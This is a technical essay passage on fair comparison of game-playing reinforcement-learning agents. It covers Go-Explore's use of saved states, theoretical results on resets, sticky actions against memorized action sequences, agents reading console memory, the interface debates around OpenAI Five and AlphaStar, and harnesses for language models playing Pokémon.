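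Quentin Gallouédec and Emmanuel Dellandréa introduced Latent Go-Explore in 2022. It learns its own description of the states instead of depending on hand-made cells, and it returns to states by playing. They reported wider exploration than earlier methods on several tasks, including Montezuma's Revenge, but wider exploration does not necessarily lead to higher scores.

In 2024, Mhammedi and colleagues wrote that Go-Explore beat the best agents trained by ordinary play on Montezuma's Revenge by a margin "that has yet to be closed". Those agents, from 2020 and 2022, lacked Go-Explore's hand-made cells as well as its access to saved states, so that access explains only part of the margin.

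The simulated robot arm experiment in the 2021 paper allows a fairer comparison because both methods used the same cells. Go-Explore's search with restoring needed no more than 20 million frames. An ordinary learning algorithm with an added reward for reaching rarely visited cells never earned the reward for placing the object, even after 50 times as many frames.

The visit counts suggest why: the agent discovered how to grasp the object but could not repeat it reliably, even though grasping earned some of the largest bonuses available. All 20 of the ordinary runs examined touched the object and got both fingers of the gripper around it, but in 18 of them the second event was at least ten times rarer than the first. Being able to return clearly matters here. But the experiment does not separate the benefit of remembering states from the benefit of restoring them, because the ordinary algorithm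 had neither an archive nor saved states.

### Planners with the same access

Planners that search inside the emulator show how much a program can gain from restoring saved states without keeping a map of the whole game. On Montezuma's Revenge, UCT, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, scored 0. Iterated Width, which drops any state that contains nothing new, scored 540. Fractal Monte Carlo, a 2018 method by Sergio Hernández Cerezo and Guillem Duran Ballester, scored 5,600. It runs many copies of the game at once and replaces those in poor positions with clones of those in better ones.

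All three can load any state they have visited. But a planner typically searches ahead from the current position, picks a move and then searches again from the new position. If the key is hundreds of actions away, the search doesn't reach it, and the planner keeps no record of promising states to return to. In the lock, such a planner could save the position at every step but would search only a few steps ahead, with no sign of which action was right until the end.

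The student's planner that reached 14,900 points supports this explanation, because its rule against exploring the same position twice works much like a cell in Go-Explore.

Programs with the same access therefore scored from 0 to 14,900, depending on how they used it. These scores can't measure how much restoring saved states contributed, because none of these planners could run without it.

### What saved states provably add

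The lock example suggests that restoring saved states helps by a modest factor and that the rest of the gain comes from memory. Theorists have proved that the gain from restoring can be exponential, but only under conditions that the lock does not meet.

One such result comes from two papers published in 2021. Both use the quantity Q\*(*s*, *a*), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays perfectly afterward. They make two main assumptions:

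- The agent knows a list of *d* numbers, φ(*s*, *a*), for every state and action, and Q\* is a weighted sum of them: Q\*(*s*, *a*) = φ(*s*, *a*) · θ. The agent does not know the weights θ.
- In every state, the best action is better than any action that is not equally good by at least a fixed amount Δ.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proved that these assumptions are not enough for an agent limited to ordinary episodes. For any learning method, some *H*-step problem requires at least 2^(*c* · min(*d*, *H*)) samples to find a nearly optimal policy, where *c* is a positive constant. The proof uses problems in which the number of available actions also grows exponentially with *d*.

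Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting*, also let the agent return to any state from an episode it has just played and continue from there, which they compare to using save files in video games. They constructed an algorithm for which the number of samples grows only polynomially in *d*, *H*, 1/Δ and the required accuracy, and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

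Wang and colleagues built a hard problem that shows where the difference comes from. The agent has to identify one special action, *a*\*. Most other actions either move the agent to another state, with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, or end all useful progress. The agent gets information about *a*\* only by happening to choose it or by surviving to the last step.

Suppose there are 100 steps and far too many actions for the agent to guess *a*\*. In ordinary play, its chance of surviving to the last step is at most 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. With saved states, it can retry each move until it succeeds, which takes at most six tries on average, so it reaches the last step in fewer than 600 tries on average. The rewards there depend directly on the hidden weights, so the agent can work out *a*\* by trying at most *d* well-chosen actions from the same saved state.

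This problem is like the combination lock, except that each step requires luck instead of the right action. Recording the actions that worked doesn't help, because repeating them may not produce the same result. Restoring a saved state preserves the lucky result, so the agent needs hundreds of tries instead of an impossibly large number.

The result does not carry over to Go-Explore's search. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already found an efficient method for deterministic problems with a linear Q\* that uses only ordinary play. They add that when a problem is small enough to list all its states, the known bounds are nearly the same whether or not the agent can query a simulator freely. The hard problem is also very unlike an Atari game, which has at most 18 actions. The number of actions in the hard problem is about e^(*d*/288), where *d* is the number of features,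 so it takes thousands of features before there are too many actions to try one by one.

Saving states can also mislead a search by preserving lucky outcomes. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway with an overpass some distance away. A search that saved the robot's position after every lucky step between the cars would find a short route straight across and replace the longer overpass route with it. No policy could follow the short route reliably. If the robot had to walk back to each saved point, it would fail so often on the road that it would probably learn to use the overpass.

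Mhammedi and colleagues extended the theory to more general value estimates, including those from neural networks. They give a statistical explanation for why restoring helps. Suppose an action leads to a future worth either 0 or 10 points, with equal probability. The correct estimate is 5, but every observation differs from it by 5, so the estimate looks wrong each time. If the agent can return to the same state and repeat the action many times, the outcomes average out to 5 and the apparent error disappears. An agent that never sees exactly the same state twice can't check its estimate this way.

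Their algorithm, SimGolf, uses these repeated samples. It needs a set 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains the true Q\*, and a problem with low coverability *C*, which roughly means that a single distribution over states and actions gives enough weight to whatever any policy might visit. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most

*H*⁵ · *C*² · log(|𝒬| / δ) / ε⁴

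to come within ε of the best policy, with a probability of failure of at most δ. This is polynomial, but *H*⁵ alone is 10 billion for a problem with 100 steps, and the algorithm would take too long to compute in practice. The same paper also presents a faster algorithm, RVFS, which needs stronger assumptions.

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that ordinary play would fail under SimGolf's assumptions. In a deterministic game, restoring a state to sample its outcomes again has no benefit, because a single observation already gives the exact outcome.

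### Starting points the agent never reached

Some methods start the agent in states that a person reached rather than states it reached by itself. In human checkpoint replay, which Ionel-Alexandru Hosu and Traian Rebedea proposed in 2016, training episodes on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye start from states saved during human play.

Backplay, which Cinjon Resnick and colleagues published in July 2018, works backward through a single demonstration, much like the backward algorithm that OpenAI announced the same month. Ecoffet and colleagues describe Backplay as an independent discovery. Resnick's team tested it on mazes and on Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow each other up.

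These starting points can help in cases where an agent's own saved states do not. If a wrong action no longer ends the attempt, the agent carries on through steps that look just like the correct ones, and finds out only at the end whether the lock opens. Saving states doesn't help, because the agent cannot tell which ones are worth keeping. But if someone else does all the exploring and gives the agent a saved state at every step of the correct route, it can start at step 100 and find the last action in at most four tries. From step 99 it needs at most four tries of two actions each, and so on back to the beginning, for a total of at most 20,200 actions.

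Starting points from outside do not always make learning easy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed a lock in which they reveal nothing at all. Each step can show so many different images that the agent practically never sees the same one twice, so it cannot recognize where it is. The starting states are a mixture:

| Starting state | Share of starts | Reward if the agent enters the correct combination |
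|---|---|---|
| On the correct route | 1/4 | 1 |
| On a decoy route that cannot be reached in normal play | 1/4 | 0 |
| Already off the route | 1/2 | 1 or 0, with equal probability |

The average reward is 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the agent gets only the last action wrong, the rewards on the correct route and the decoy route swap, and the average is still 1/2. Any other fixed sequence of actions takes the agent off the route, where the average is also 1/2. The agent therefore learns nothing from these starts and has to play from the beginning as usual, which takes exponentially many attempts.

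If the agent can also reload a particular state, the trick no longer works. The agent can load the same image at the last step several times and try both actions. A state on the correct route gives a fixed reward for each action, a decoy gives the opposite rewards, and a state off the route gives random rewards. Once the agent can tell the last step's states apart, it can use them to identify the states one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

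Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this combination hybrid resets. They proved that it makes learning efficient for a broad class of problems in which a few hidden states produce a very large number of images, provided the supplied starting states cover the hidden states well. Their method needs only a list of candidate policies, which doesn't have to contain the best one. They also proved that neither power is enough by itself in this setting. Backplay and the backward algorithm load the same recorded states many times, so in practice they have both powers.

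Mhammedi and colleagues' positive result for saved states assumes that estimates of Q\* are available, but these agents have none. Without such estimates, an agent can need exponentially many samples even with a generative model, which it can query at any state and action.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) examines whether supplied starting points are enough when the list of policies contains the best one, using two definitions of good coverage. If the starts only have to give enough weight to the states that each policy visits, the number of samples can still grow exponentially with *H*. If they must also give enough weight to every state that a single action can lead to, the growth is exponential in √*H*. Ignoring constants, the stronger requirement reduces e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) for a problem of 100 steps.

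## Whether a solution found without randomness survives randomness

A program can exploit a deterministic game without loading any saved state. It can restart the game and repeat the best sequence of button presses it has found, changing one press along the way. Machado and colleagues describe a program, the Brute, built on this idea.

### How the Brute memorizes a game

The Brute stores everything it has tried as a tree of histories, where a history is the full list of actions and frames since the start of the game. It does not interpret the frames. In a deterministic game, the actions determine the frames, so the tree is effectively a record of button presses and the points they earned.

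After each game, the program works back from the last action to the first and updates the value of each one:

value(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max over *b* of value(*h′*, *b*)

Here *r* is the number of points that action *a* earned after history *h*, and *h′* is the history that followed. An action the program has never tried has a value of minus infinity. The value is therefore the best total the program has achieved from that point onward. One observation of each action is enough because the result never changes.

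In the next game, the Brute takes the action with the highest value at each step, except that it acts at random with probability 0.005 / log(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of times it has been at that point. It therefore experiments less with early actions than with later ones. Suppose its best sequence earns 500 points, and a random action at step 300 leads to a game that earns 650. The update carries the higher total back to the start, and the Brute follows the new sequence in the next game.

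The Brute does all of this in ordinary episodes, so a ban on saved states would not affect it, but it needs every game to start identically. A reset can leave the emulator's timers, registers and memory in different conditions, and the Arcade Learning Environment includes code that guarantees a single starting configuration.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ), on five games. DQN uses a neural network. Sarsa(λ) is an older learning rule, which they combined with hand-designed features describing the relative positions of colored shapes on the screen. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames, and its score was its average over the last 100 training episodes. They ran the Brute and Sarsa(λ) 24 times per game, but DQN only five times because it needs more expensive hardware.

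In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. It did worse than both learners on the other three games, scoring only about a quarter as much as DQN on Beam Rider. In an earlier comparison that used a different procedure, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. An agent could therefore get high scores on this benchmark without being able to react to the screen.

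### What sticky actions do to a recording

Sticky actions have one parameter, the stickiness ς. If the agent chooses action *a* at step *t*, the environment executes

*A*ₜ = *a* with probability 1 − ς, or *A*ₜ₋₁ with probability ς,

where *A*ₜ₋₁ is the action it executed at the previous step. With the usual ς = 0.25, a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time and two steps late 5% of the time. In general, the delay is *k* steps with probability ς^*k* · (1 − ς). The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped, which would make an immediate response unlikely.

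Suppose a recording contains 100 successive actions, each different from the one before, and every action must take effect exactly on time. The probability that the recording works is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

Real games are more forgiving because an action can often take effect a few frames late and still work. The environment makes the random draw on every emulator frame, and many agents hold each action for four frames. A new action therefore has a 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6%, chance of taking effect within its four frames. If the exact frame didn't matter, 100 different actions would all succeed about 68% of the time. But a late press can leave the character a pixel or two from its recorded position, and replaying a recording cannot correct the error before the next jump.

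A useful test must also leave the game playable for an agent that watches the screen. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. If the environment sometimes substituted a random action, it could make a careful player jump off. With sticky actions, the player can choose "do nothing" before landing near the edge, and the earlier jump is unlikely to persist long enough to send the player over.

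Machado and colleagues added sticky actions and repeated their experiment. In each cell of the table, the first score comes from the deterministic game and the second from the game with sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | DQN | Sarsa(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 |
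| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11%. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's performance fell substantially, which is fair, although Sarsa(λ) also lost 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. Castro and colleagues later tested DQN and Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Scores were usually lower with sticky actions, but Rainbow still outscored DQN.

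In the second half of Machado and colleagues' experiment, the Brute also trained with sticky actions, and it failed because it could no longer learn. A delay that shows on the screen creates a new history, and the Brute has no data on what follows. If a history includes 20 changes of action, each on time with probability 0.75, the Brute would return to it in only about 0.3% of attempts.

In 2015, before Go-Explore, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone tested how well agents trained without randomness coped with it. They evolved neural networks to play 61 Atari games and tested them with no-ops, random actions and repeated actions. Networks trained without randomness did significantly worse once the test included even mild randomness. Those trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the disturbances. Machado and colleagues reproduce these results.

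### Why random no-ops are a weaker test

Random no-ops delay the start of play by up to 30 frames, or half a second. Many Atari games move their hazards on a timer, so the delay puts enemies in slightly different places and a single recorded sequence of actions no longer works. Machado and colleagues report that the delay has no effect in Freeway.

After the opening no-ops, the game is deterministic again. There are only 31 possible delays, from 0 to 30 frames, so a program could in principle store 31 recordings and work out from the first few frames which one to play. Machado and colleagues list as a drawback of no-ops that programs like the Brute still perform well. With sticky actions, a game with 1,000 changes of action has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of prompt and late responses, far too many to store.

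Ecoffet and colleagues accept the point in the 2019 paper, writing that no-ops leave "much determinism that can be exploited".

### The retests of December 2018

On 3 December 2018, Lehman and colleagues responded to criticism of their no-ops test by publishing scores for the existing networks under sticky actions, without further training. On 12 December, they added scores for networks trained with sticky actions in the second phase, although the search phase was still deterministic.

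| Networks | Trained and tested with no-ops | Same networks, tested with sticky actions | Trained and tested with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, without domain knowledge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, with domain knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, with domain knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The first two figures in the middle column are in the reverse order from the announcement's update, which lists 19,540 for the networks with domain knowledge and 72,543 for those without. The update's figures would mean that the version without domain knowledge had doubled its score on a harder test. In the online discussion, Joost Huizinga gave 19,540 as the score without domain knowledge, down from 35,410, so the update almost certainly has the two figures swapped.

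Sticky actions therefore reduced the scores of the networks without domain knowledge by 45% and those of the networks with it by 85%. The second drop is larger partly because those games were so long. The networks with domain knowledge had solved 29 levels on average without sticky actions. At the same number of points per level, their score of 72,543 with sticky actions corresponds to about four and a half levels. If every level carried the same risk of ending the game, those averages would mean a risk of about 3% per level without sticky actions and 18% with them. That sixfold increase is serious, but it does not mean that the networks were blindly repeating a fixed sequence of actions.

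The reduced score of 19,540 was still well above the previous record of 11,347, so the new record depended on the easier training conditions but not on the easier test.

The retraining results are the best evidence from 2018 that a deterministic search can lead to a robust policy. Without domain knowledge, the retrained networks recovered almost all of the loss. The routes were usable, and the first networks had mainly lacked practice at recovering from small timing errors. With domain knowledge, the score recovered to only 60% of the original, although Lehman and colleagues noted that more training could have raised it a little. The higher scores in the January 2019 paper also came from training with sticky actions. For the version without domain knowledge, however, the team had also increased the recordings per network from four to ten, which may explain part of that improvement.

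### The busy highway

Ecoffet and colleagues had already given a counterexample in 2019 with the robot at the busy highway, mentioned earlier, whose safe route is a bridge. In a deterministic simulator, the same cars pass at the same moments in every attempt, so the search eventually finds a gap in the traffic and keeps the route across the road instead of the detour over the bridge.

Suppose the road has six lanes, and the best policy crosses each one only half the time. A search that saves its position after every lane needs about two tries per lane, or 12 in all. Once the traffic is random, a robot that starts from the roadside succeeds in 1 attempt out of 64, or 1.6%.

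The second phase would then stall in the middle of the road, because it moves the starting point earlier only when at least 10% of attempts match the recording's score. The robot succeeds 50% of the time with one lane left to cross, 25% with two, 12.5% with three, and 6.25% with four. That last rate is below the threshold, so the start never moves back to the roadside, where the robot could have chosen the bridge.

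Even a robot that started at the roadside and headed for the bridge might get no credit. To save time, the training algorithm stops any attempt that falls more than 50 steps behind the recording in reaching the same score. If the reward is just across the road and the detour adds more than 50 steps, the attempt ends before the robot reaches the reward.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose two remedies, the simpler of which is to train on more of the routes from the search, perhaps all of them, so that some go over the bridge. Taking the best recording from each of ten searches would not be enough, because the best recording would take the shorter route every time. They also warn that if most of the collected experience depends on luck, learning from it could be slower than starting from scratch.

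Their other remedy, which policy-based Go-Explore later adopted, is to keep the randomness on during the search and have the robot return to earlier places by its own actions.

Under sticky actions, a fixed sequence of button presses usually fails whether the route behind it is sound or lucky, so replaying each recording would not reliably distinguish the two. Researchers instead have to train a policy that can react, which is the computationally demanding part of the method.

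Ecoffet and colleagues do not establish how common such problems are. Montezuma's Revenge does not appear to be one, since training on ten recordings at once worked for that game.

### The Pitfall routes that failed

On Pitfall, the search with domain knowledge found routes that were worth 70,264 points on average and lasted up to 20 minutes. Ecoffet and colleagues tried to train five networks, each on one full-length route from a different search. The starting point for training never got close to the beginning of the game in any of the five attempts.

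They then cut the routes roughly in half, ending each at its last treasure. The shortened routes lasted about nine minutes and were worth 35,824 points on average. Networks trained on them averaged 59,494 points over ten runs, more than the 45,643 points of the best recording they had learned from. The method could therefore work on Pitfall, despite the earlier failures.

Sticky actions are unlikely to be the main cause. Lehman and colleagues had trained the November networks only with no-ops, and even then could not train them reliably on the longest routes.

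The team still suspected that the game's look-alike rooms were part of the problem. One recording in the 2019 paper passes through two rooms that each contain a blue pool, a swinging vine, three rolling logs and a scorpion, crossing one from right to left and the other from left to right. The recording can be replayed without identifying the room, but a network that plays from the screen has to tell the two apart, and only the small digits of the score and clock reliably distinguish them.

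The network had a form of memory that could have helped it track the rooms it had visited. But training usually began partway through a route, without the history of earlier rooms, so the network had little chance to learn to use that memory. If this explanation is right, loading saved states made the second phase harder in this respect.

The experiment cannot determine the cause, because the networks trained on short routes also had the advantage of learning from four routes each, while those trained on full-length routes had only one. The team had no time to try several long routes together. On Montezuma's Revenge, extra recordings had made training much more reliable.

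### What a score under randomness certifies

A good average score under sticky actions is strong evidence that a network reacts to what happens in the game. Ecoffet and colleagues' final networks without domain knowledge finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 99.8% of test games with no-ops and sticky actions, which a fixed sequence of actions could not plausibly do.

A test of robustness applies only to the kind of randomness it uses. In November 2018, Go-Explore's networks performed very well with no-ops, but their scores fell by 45% to 85% with sticky actions. Sticky actions change only the timing of button presses, so a good result with them does not show that a network can handle other disturbances, such as an enemy that moves at a new speed.

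A test score also describes only one saved network, and the training process may be much less stable. Machado and colleagues report that Sarsa(λ) averaged 15,600 points in the game Centipede after 100 million frames of training, but only 1,189 after 200 million. A researcher who tested only the best saved network would report the first figure and miss the drop. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that their training could go wrong after finding a solution, so they chose among many saved networks.

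The test also cannot show how the network learned. If one team trained a network by ordinary play with sticky actions on, and another produced an identical network from a deterministic search with saved states, the two networks would get the same score. To compare the learning methods, researchers have to control the training conditions, as Machado and colleagues did with the Brute and Toromanoff and colleagues require in their protocol.

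## Reading the game's memory instead of the screen

An agent that plays from the screen has to interpret the image before choosing an action. An agent that reads the console's memory can skip much of that work, and it may also receive information that no player could see. This advantage doesn't depend on saved states or determinism, so a memory-reading agent can train in ordinary episodes with sticky actions and pass every robustness test while still having more information than the agents it is compared with.

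### What the bytes contain

The Atari's 128 bytes of memory must hold everything a game tracks, including positions, timers and health. *The Arcade Learning Environment* points out that this makes the memory Markovian, so its current contents are enough to predict what comes next without any history. A single screen image often isn't enough. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) explains that enemy shots in Space Invaders can appear on only every second frame because of the console's limited hardware, so an agent that looks at the wrong frames never sees them.

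The console's memory also contains information that is hard to infer from the screen. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that their networks failed on long Pitfall routes partly because some rooms look alike. Memory records which room the player is in, so a network that could read it would not have had to distinguish those rooms by their appearance.

### Learning from raw bytes

The first published Atari benchmark included an agent whose only input was the game's memory. The agent treated each of the 1,024 bits as a separate input and added one for every pair of bits, set to 1 when both bits were 1, for a total of 524,800 inputs. It estimated an action's value as a weighted sum of these inputs, and the pairs allowed the sum to represent the product of two stored numbers.

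The memory agent did significantly better than BASS, the strongest of the four screen-based methods, on 20 games and significantly worse on 29. It scored 44 on Boxing, where the best screen agent scored 16, but 304 on Zaxxon, where the best screen agent scored 3,365. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 0.3 points, the same as random play. *The Arcade Learning Environment* calls the overall result surprising and suggests that the screen image has a structure that is hard to recover from the bits in memory.

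Neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object, which a learning method can exploit, but neighboring bytes of memory may hold unrelated values, such as a timer and part of the score. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) describes further obstacles. Some games pack an object's type, orientation and offset into a single byte, and Kangaroo spreads the player's position over several values, some of which are codes for a height rather than coordinates.

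Sygnowski and Michalewski tried again with neural networks trained by the method behind DQN. Their scores come from the best test period in each training run.

| Input | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 213 | 1,808 | 54 |
| Memory only, two hidden layers | 100 | 1,360 | 58 |
| Memory only, four hidden layers | 178 | 2,680 | 66 |
| Screen and memory, better of two designs | 144 | 1,700 | not reported |
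| Memory agent from the original benchmark | 4 | 594 | 29 |

The neural networks did far better than the original memory agent using the same 128 bytes, so the learning method mattered more here than access to memory. Networks that read only memory did better than the screen-only network on Seaquest but worse on Breakout. Networks given both inputs did worse than the screen-only network on both games, although they contained a copy of it and could in principle have ignored the memory bytes.

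These comparisons are rough. Scores varied widely between test periods, and picking the best period inflates every method's score. When the researchers retested the Breakout networks with new random seeds, the scores were about 30% lower. A setting unrelated to memory also had a large effect. The smaller memory network's score on Seaquest rose from 1,360 to 2,064 when it chose an action every eight frames instead of every four.

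Seaquest also shows that an agent can receive information and never learn to use it. The player controls a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The oxygen level and the number of rescued divers are in memory, but Sygnowski and Michalewski report that their memory agents took no account of these counters, even the ones that outscored the screen agent.

### Labels for the bytes

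People can do the decoding that these networks failed to do. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated source code to identify 308 variables across 22 games. Fifteen are from Montezuma's Revenge, including the room number. Their tool, AtariARI, labels every frame with these variables.

The labels were intended for grading learned summaries of the screen. Suppose a researcher has trained a network to summarize Atari screens as a list of 256 numbers. To test whether the summary captures what matters in the game, the researcher freezes the network and trains a simple linear classifier to predict each labelled variable, such as the ball's position, from the summary. If the classifier succeeds, the summary contains that information in an easily usable form. The classifier is graded by its F1 score, which accounts for both false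 alarms and misses and is 1 for perfect prediction.

On Bowling, the summaries from Anand and colleagues' own method scored 0.96, compared with 0.48 for an untrained network. On Asteroids their method scored only 0.49, but a network trained directly on the labels reached just 0.52, so the game itself is hard to summarize this way. Without the labels, readers could have mistaken the low score for a weakness in the method.

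Nobody has much reason to object to this use of memory, because the network under test sees only the screen and the memory supplies the correct answers. Other researchers have used the tool in the same way. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, 2023), for example, used the same labels on 20 games to study networks that see partly masked images.

OCAtari turns the bytes in the game's memory into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colors. To find out what each byte meant, its developers had people and programs play while a vision program tracked the objects on the screen, then looked for bytes that changed along with the objects. They also altered bytes to see what moved on the screen.

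Decoding memory this way is about 50 times faster than finding the same objects by color in the picture. It also lists objects that are missing from the picture, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man that blinks out for a frame.

OCAtari proposes the lists for training agents as well as for testing vision methods. On eight games, agents given the coordinates of every moving object in the last two frames did at least as well as agents that learned from pixels. The contrast with the raw-byte experiments suggests that much of the benefit comes from the human work of decoding the memory. An agent that plays from such a list benefits from both access to memory and domain knowledge, and a results table should mention both.

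### Where Go-Explore got its facts

The game's memory stores the explorer's room and position, but the version of Go-Explore that used domain knowledge read them from the screen, partly to keep hidden information out of the search. Ecoffet and colleagues added that working from pixels is closer to how one would approach a real-world problem.

They also had a practical reason. When the explorer walks into a new room in Montezuma's Revenge, the screen goes black for a few frames, and the game updates the room number and coordinates at different moments. A program that read memory during those frames could combine the new room with the old position, and the search would then record a cell for a place the explorer had never been.

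The screen-reading program was simple. It found the main character by searching for pixels with a red value of 228, which occur only in that character in both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. If the character's position jumped from the far right of the screen to the far left, the program recorded a move to the next room to the right. It counted a new level whenever the character left a treasure room, and it found keys by matching their shape in the part of the screen that shows what the character is carrying.

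Without access to memory, a death in Montezuma's Revenge can look just like a move to another room, because the game puts the explorer back where it entered the room. The team could have handled this case but considered it needlessly complicated, so they ended every attempt at the loss of a life. This helps explain why the search departed from the 2017 recommendation to play on until the game is over. Working from pixels also still required human knowledge of the games, such as the fact that underground passages in Pitfall skip three rooms at a time.

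For the simulated robot arm in 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues instead built the cells from the physics simulator's internal state: the gripper's position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where there were doors, the positions of the door and latch. They note that other researchers had extracted similar information from camera footage of real robots.

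The arm's finished policy also relied on the simulator. Its inputs were the true positions and velocities of the robot's parts, the object and the doors, and a record of which things were colliding. The Atari networks played from the screen in the final test, but the policies that achieved the 99% success rate on the shelves still used the simulator's state. Running one of them on a real arm would require another source for those measurements. Robots such as ANYmal do not have this problem, because only their teacher policies received the true state.

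### OpenAI Five and the Dota 2 interface

The most public arguments about reading a game's state concerned matches against people. OpenAI Five was a team of five programs that played Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five. It received its information through the game's programming interface for bots, not from the screen.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives two reasons for not using the screen: the project was about strategy rather than vision, and rendering every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation many times over. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), the researchers estimated that rendering would take thousands more graphics processors.

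OpenAI took care to include only information that a human player could also get. But a person has to click through menus and move around the map to collect it, while the network received all of it at every step. GamesBeat called the design decision "somewhat controversial". A Vice article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating* argued that people would probably call it cheating if a human player did the same in a competitive match.

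Speed was a related complaint. The bots chose an action every four frames, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI calculated that they noticed an event an average of 1.5 frames after it happened and could respond one frame later. At 33 milliseconds a frame, that is an average reaction time of 82.5 milliseconds, faster than the human team's.

Before an exhibition match, OpenAI raised the bots' reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no sign that this changed how they played. It also lifted several restrictions on the game, which made the match closer to normal Dota 2. But the slower reactions didn't change what information the bots received, and the 2019 paper still describes a network that receives everything available at once. Cost is a good reason to train this way, as OpenAI argues, but a win over people who had to search the screen is still not a win on equal terms. The paper openly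 describes this difference.

### AlphaStar and the camera

DeepMind changed more in response to similar complaints. Its program AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player commands an army across a map much larger than the screen. In the matches DeepMind (2019) announced in January, AlphaStar's network received a list of units and their properties from the game's raw interface.

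AlphaStar could see the whole map in detail at once, except for areas far from its own units, which the game hides under fog. Human players see only a small overview map and whatever the camera is pointing at. Irpan (2019) considered this one of two fair criticisms of AlphaStar, along with how fast it issued commands.

In one match against AlphaStar, the professional player MaNa built Dark Templars, cloaked units that appear on the screen only as a faint shimmer. As soon as the Dark Templars came within range, AlphaStar began building units that can detect them. Irpan argues that no human could have reacted so quickly, and that raw data greatly weakens cloaking in general. Exact health values probably also helped AlphaStar concentrate its fire without wasting shots. In these cases, the interface changed the value of particular moves as well as sparing the agent from having to interpret the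 screen.

AlphaStar won its first ten games against professionals. DeepMind then fielded a new version with a limited field of view like a human player's, and it lost to MaNa, as the StarCraft community site TL.net reported in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019). One reader suggested a more accurate headline: 10–0 with the raw interface and 0–1 with the camera. Another replied that, by DeepMind's figures, the camera version was only slightly weaker and would probably win six or seven games out of ten. A program that wins 65% of its games loses about one in three, so a single defeat is weak evidence that the camera mattered.

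*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* later that year, describes a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera to gather information and played with delays and a limit on its rate of actions. The paper explains that StarCraft was designed around human limits and that "removing those constraints changes the nature of the game". Critics of the January matches had made much the same point.

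The new version still did not look at pixels. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals said that AlphaStar received only information available from a human camera view, but perceived the game as numbers through a computer interface. The camera therefore limited which facts AlphaStar received without requiring it to extract them from an image. Matching human conditions exactly is difficult. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* lists mouse accuracy, the difference between combat and other actions, and control of the camera as factors that a simple count of actions per minute leaves out.

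Not all StarCraft II projects followed DeepMind's lead. *TStarBot-X* (2020) says that its developers removed the camera restriction to make learning easier. This is a reasonable choice for a project with limited computing power, and because the paper discloses it, readers know to compare the agent with the January version of AlphaStar.

### Language models and their harnesses

Since 2025, much of the interest in game-playing AI has shifted to language models, especially ones playing Pokémon on the Game Boy. A language model needs a harness, the software that gives it observations, tools and memory. The harness can show the model a screenshot, but it can also read the console's memory and list the character's coordinates, the squares the character can walk on and the team's health as text, so that the model hardly needs the screenshot.

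*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents on medical tasks, offers a definition that works equally well for games. A harness consists of three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*. At each step *t*,

*c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ), *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ), (*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ~ *U*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; *x*),

and the loop continues until *T*(*s*ₜ) signals a stop. Here *s*ₜ is the current state, *c*ₜ is what the model sees, π is the model, *a*ₜ is its response, *o*ₜ is the resulting observation and *x* is the task. In a Pokémon harness, *C* determines whether the model sees a screenshot, a decoded map or both. *U* determines whether the model has to press each button itself or can ask to walk to a door and leave the route to a path-finding program. Two harnesses can therefore set very different tasks in the same game.

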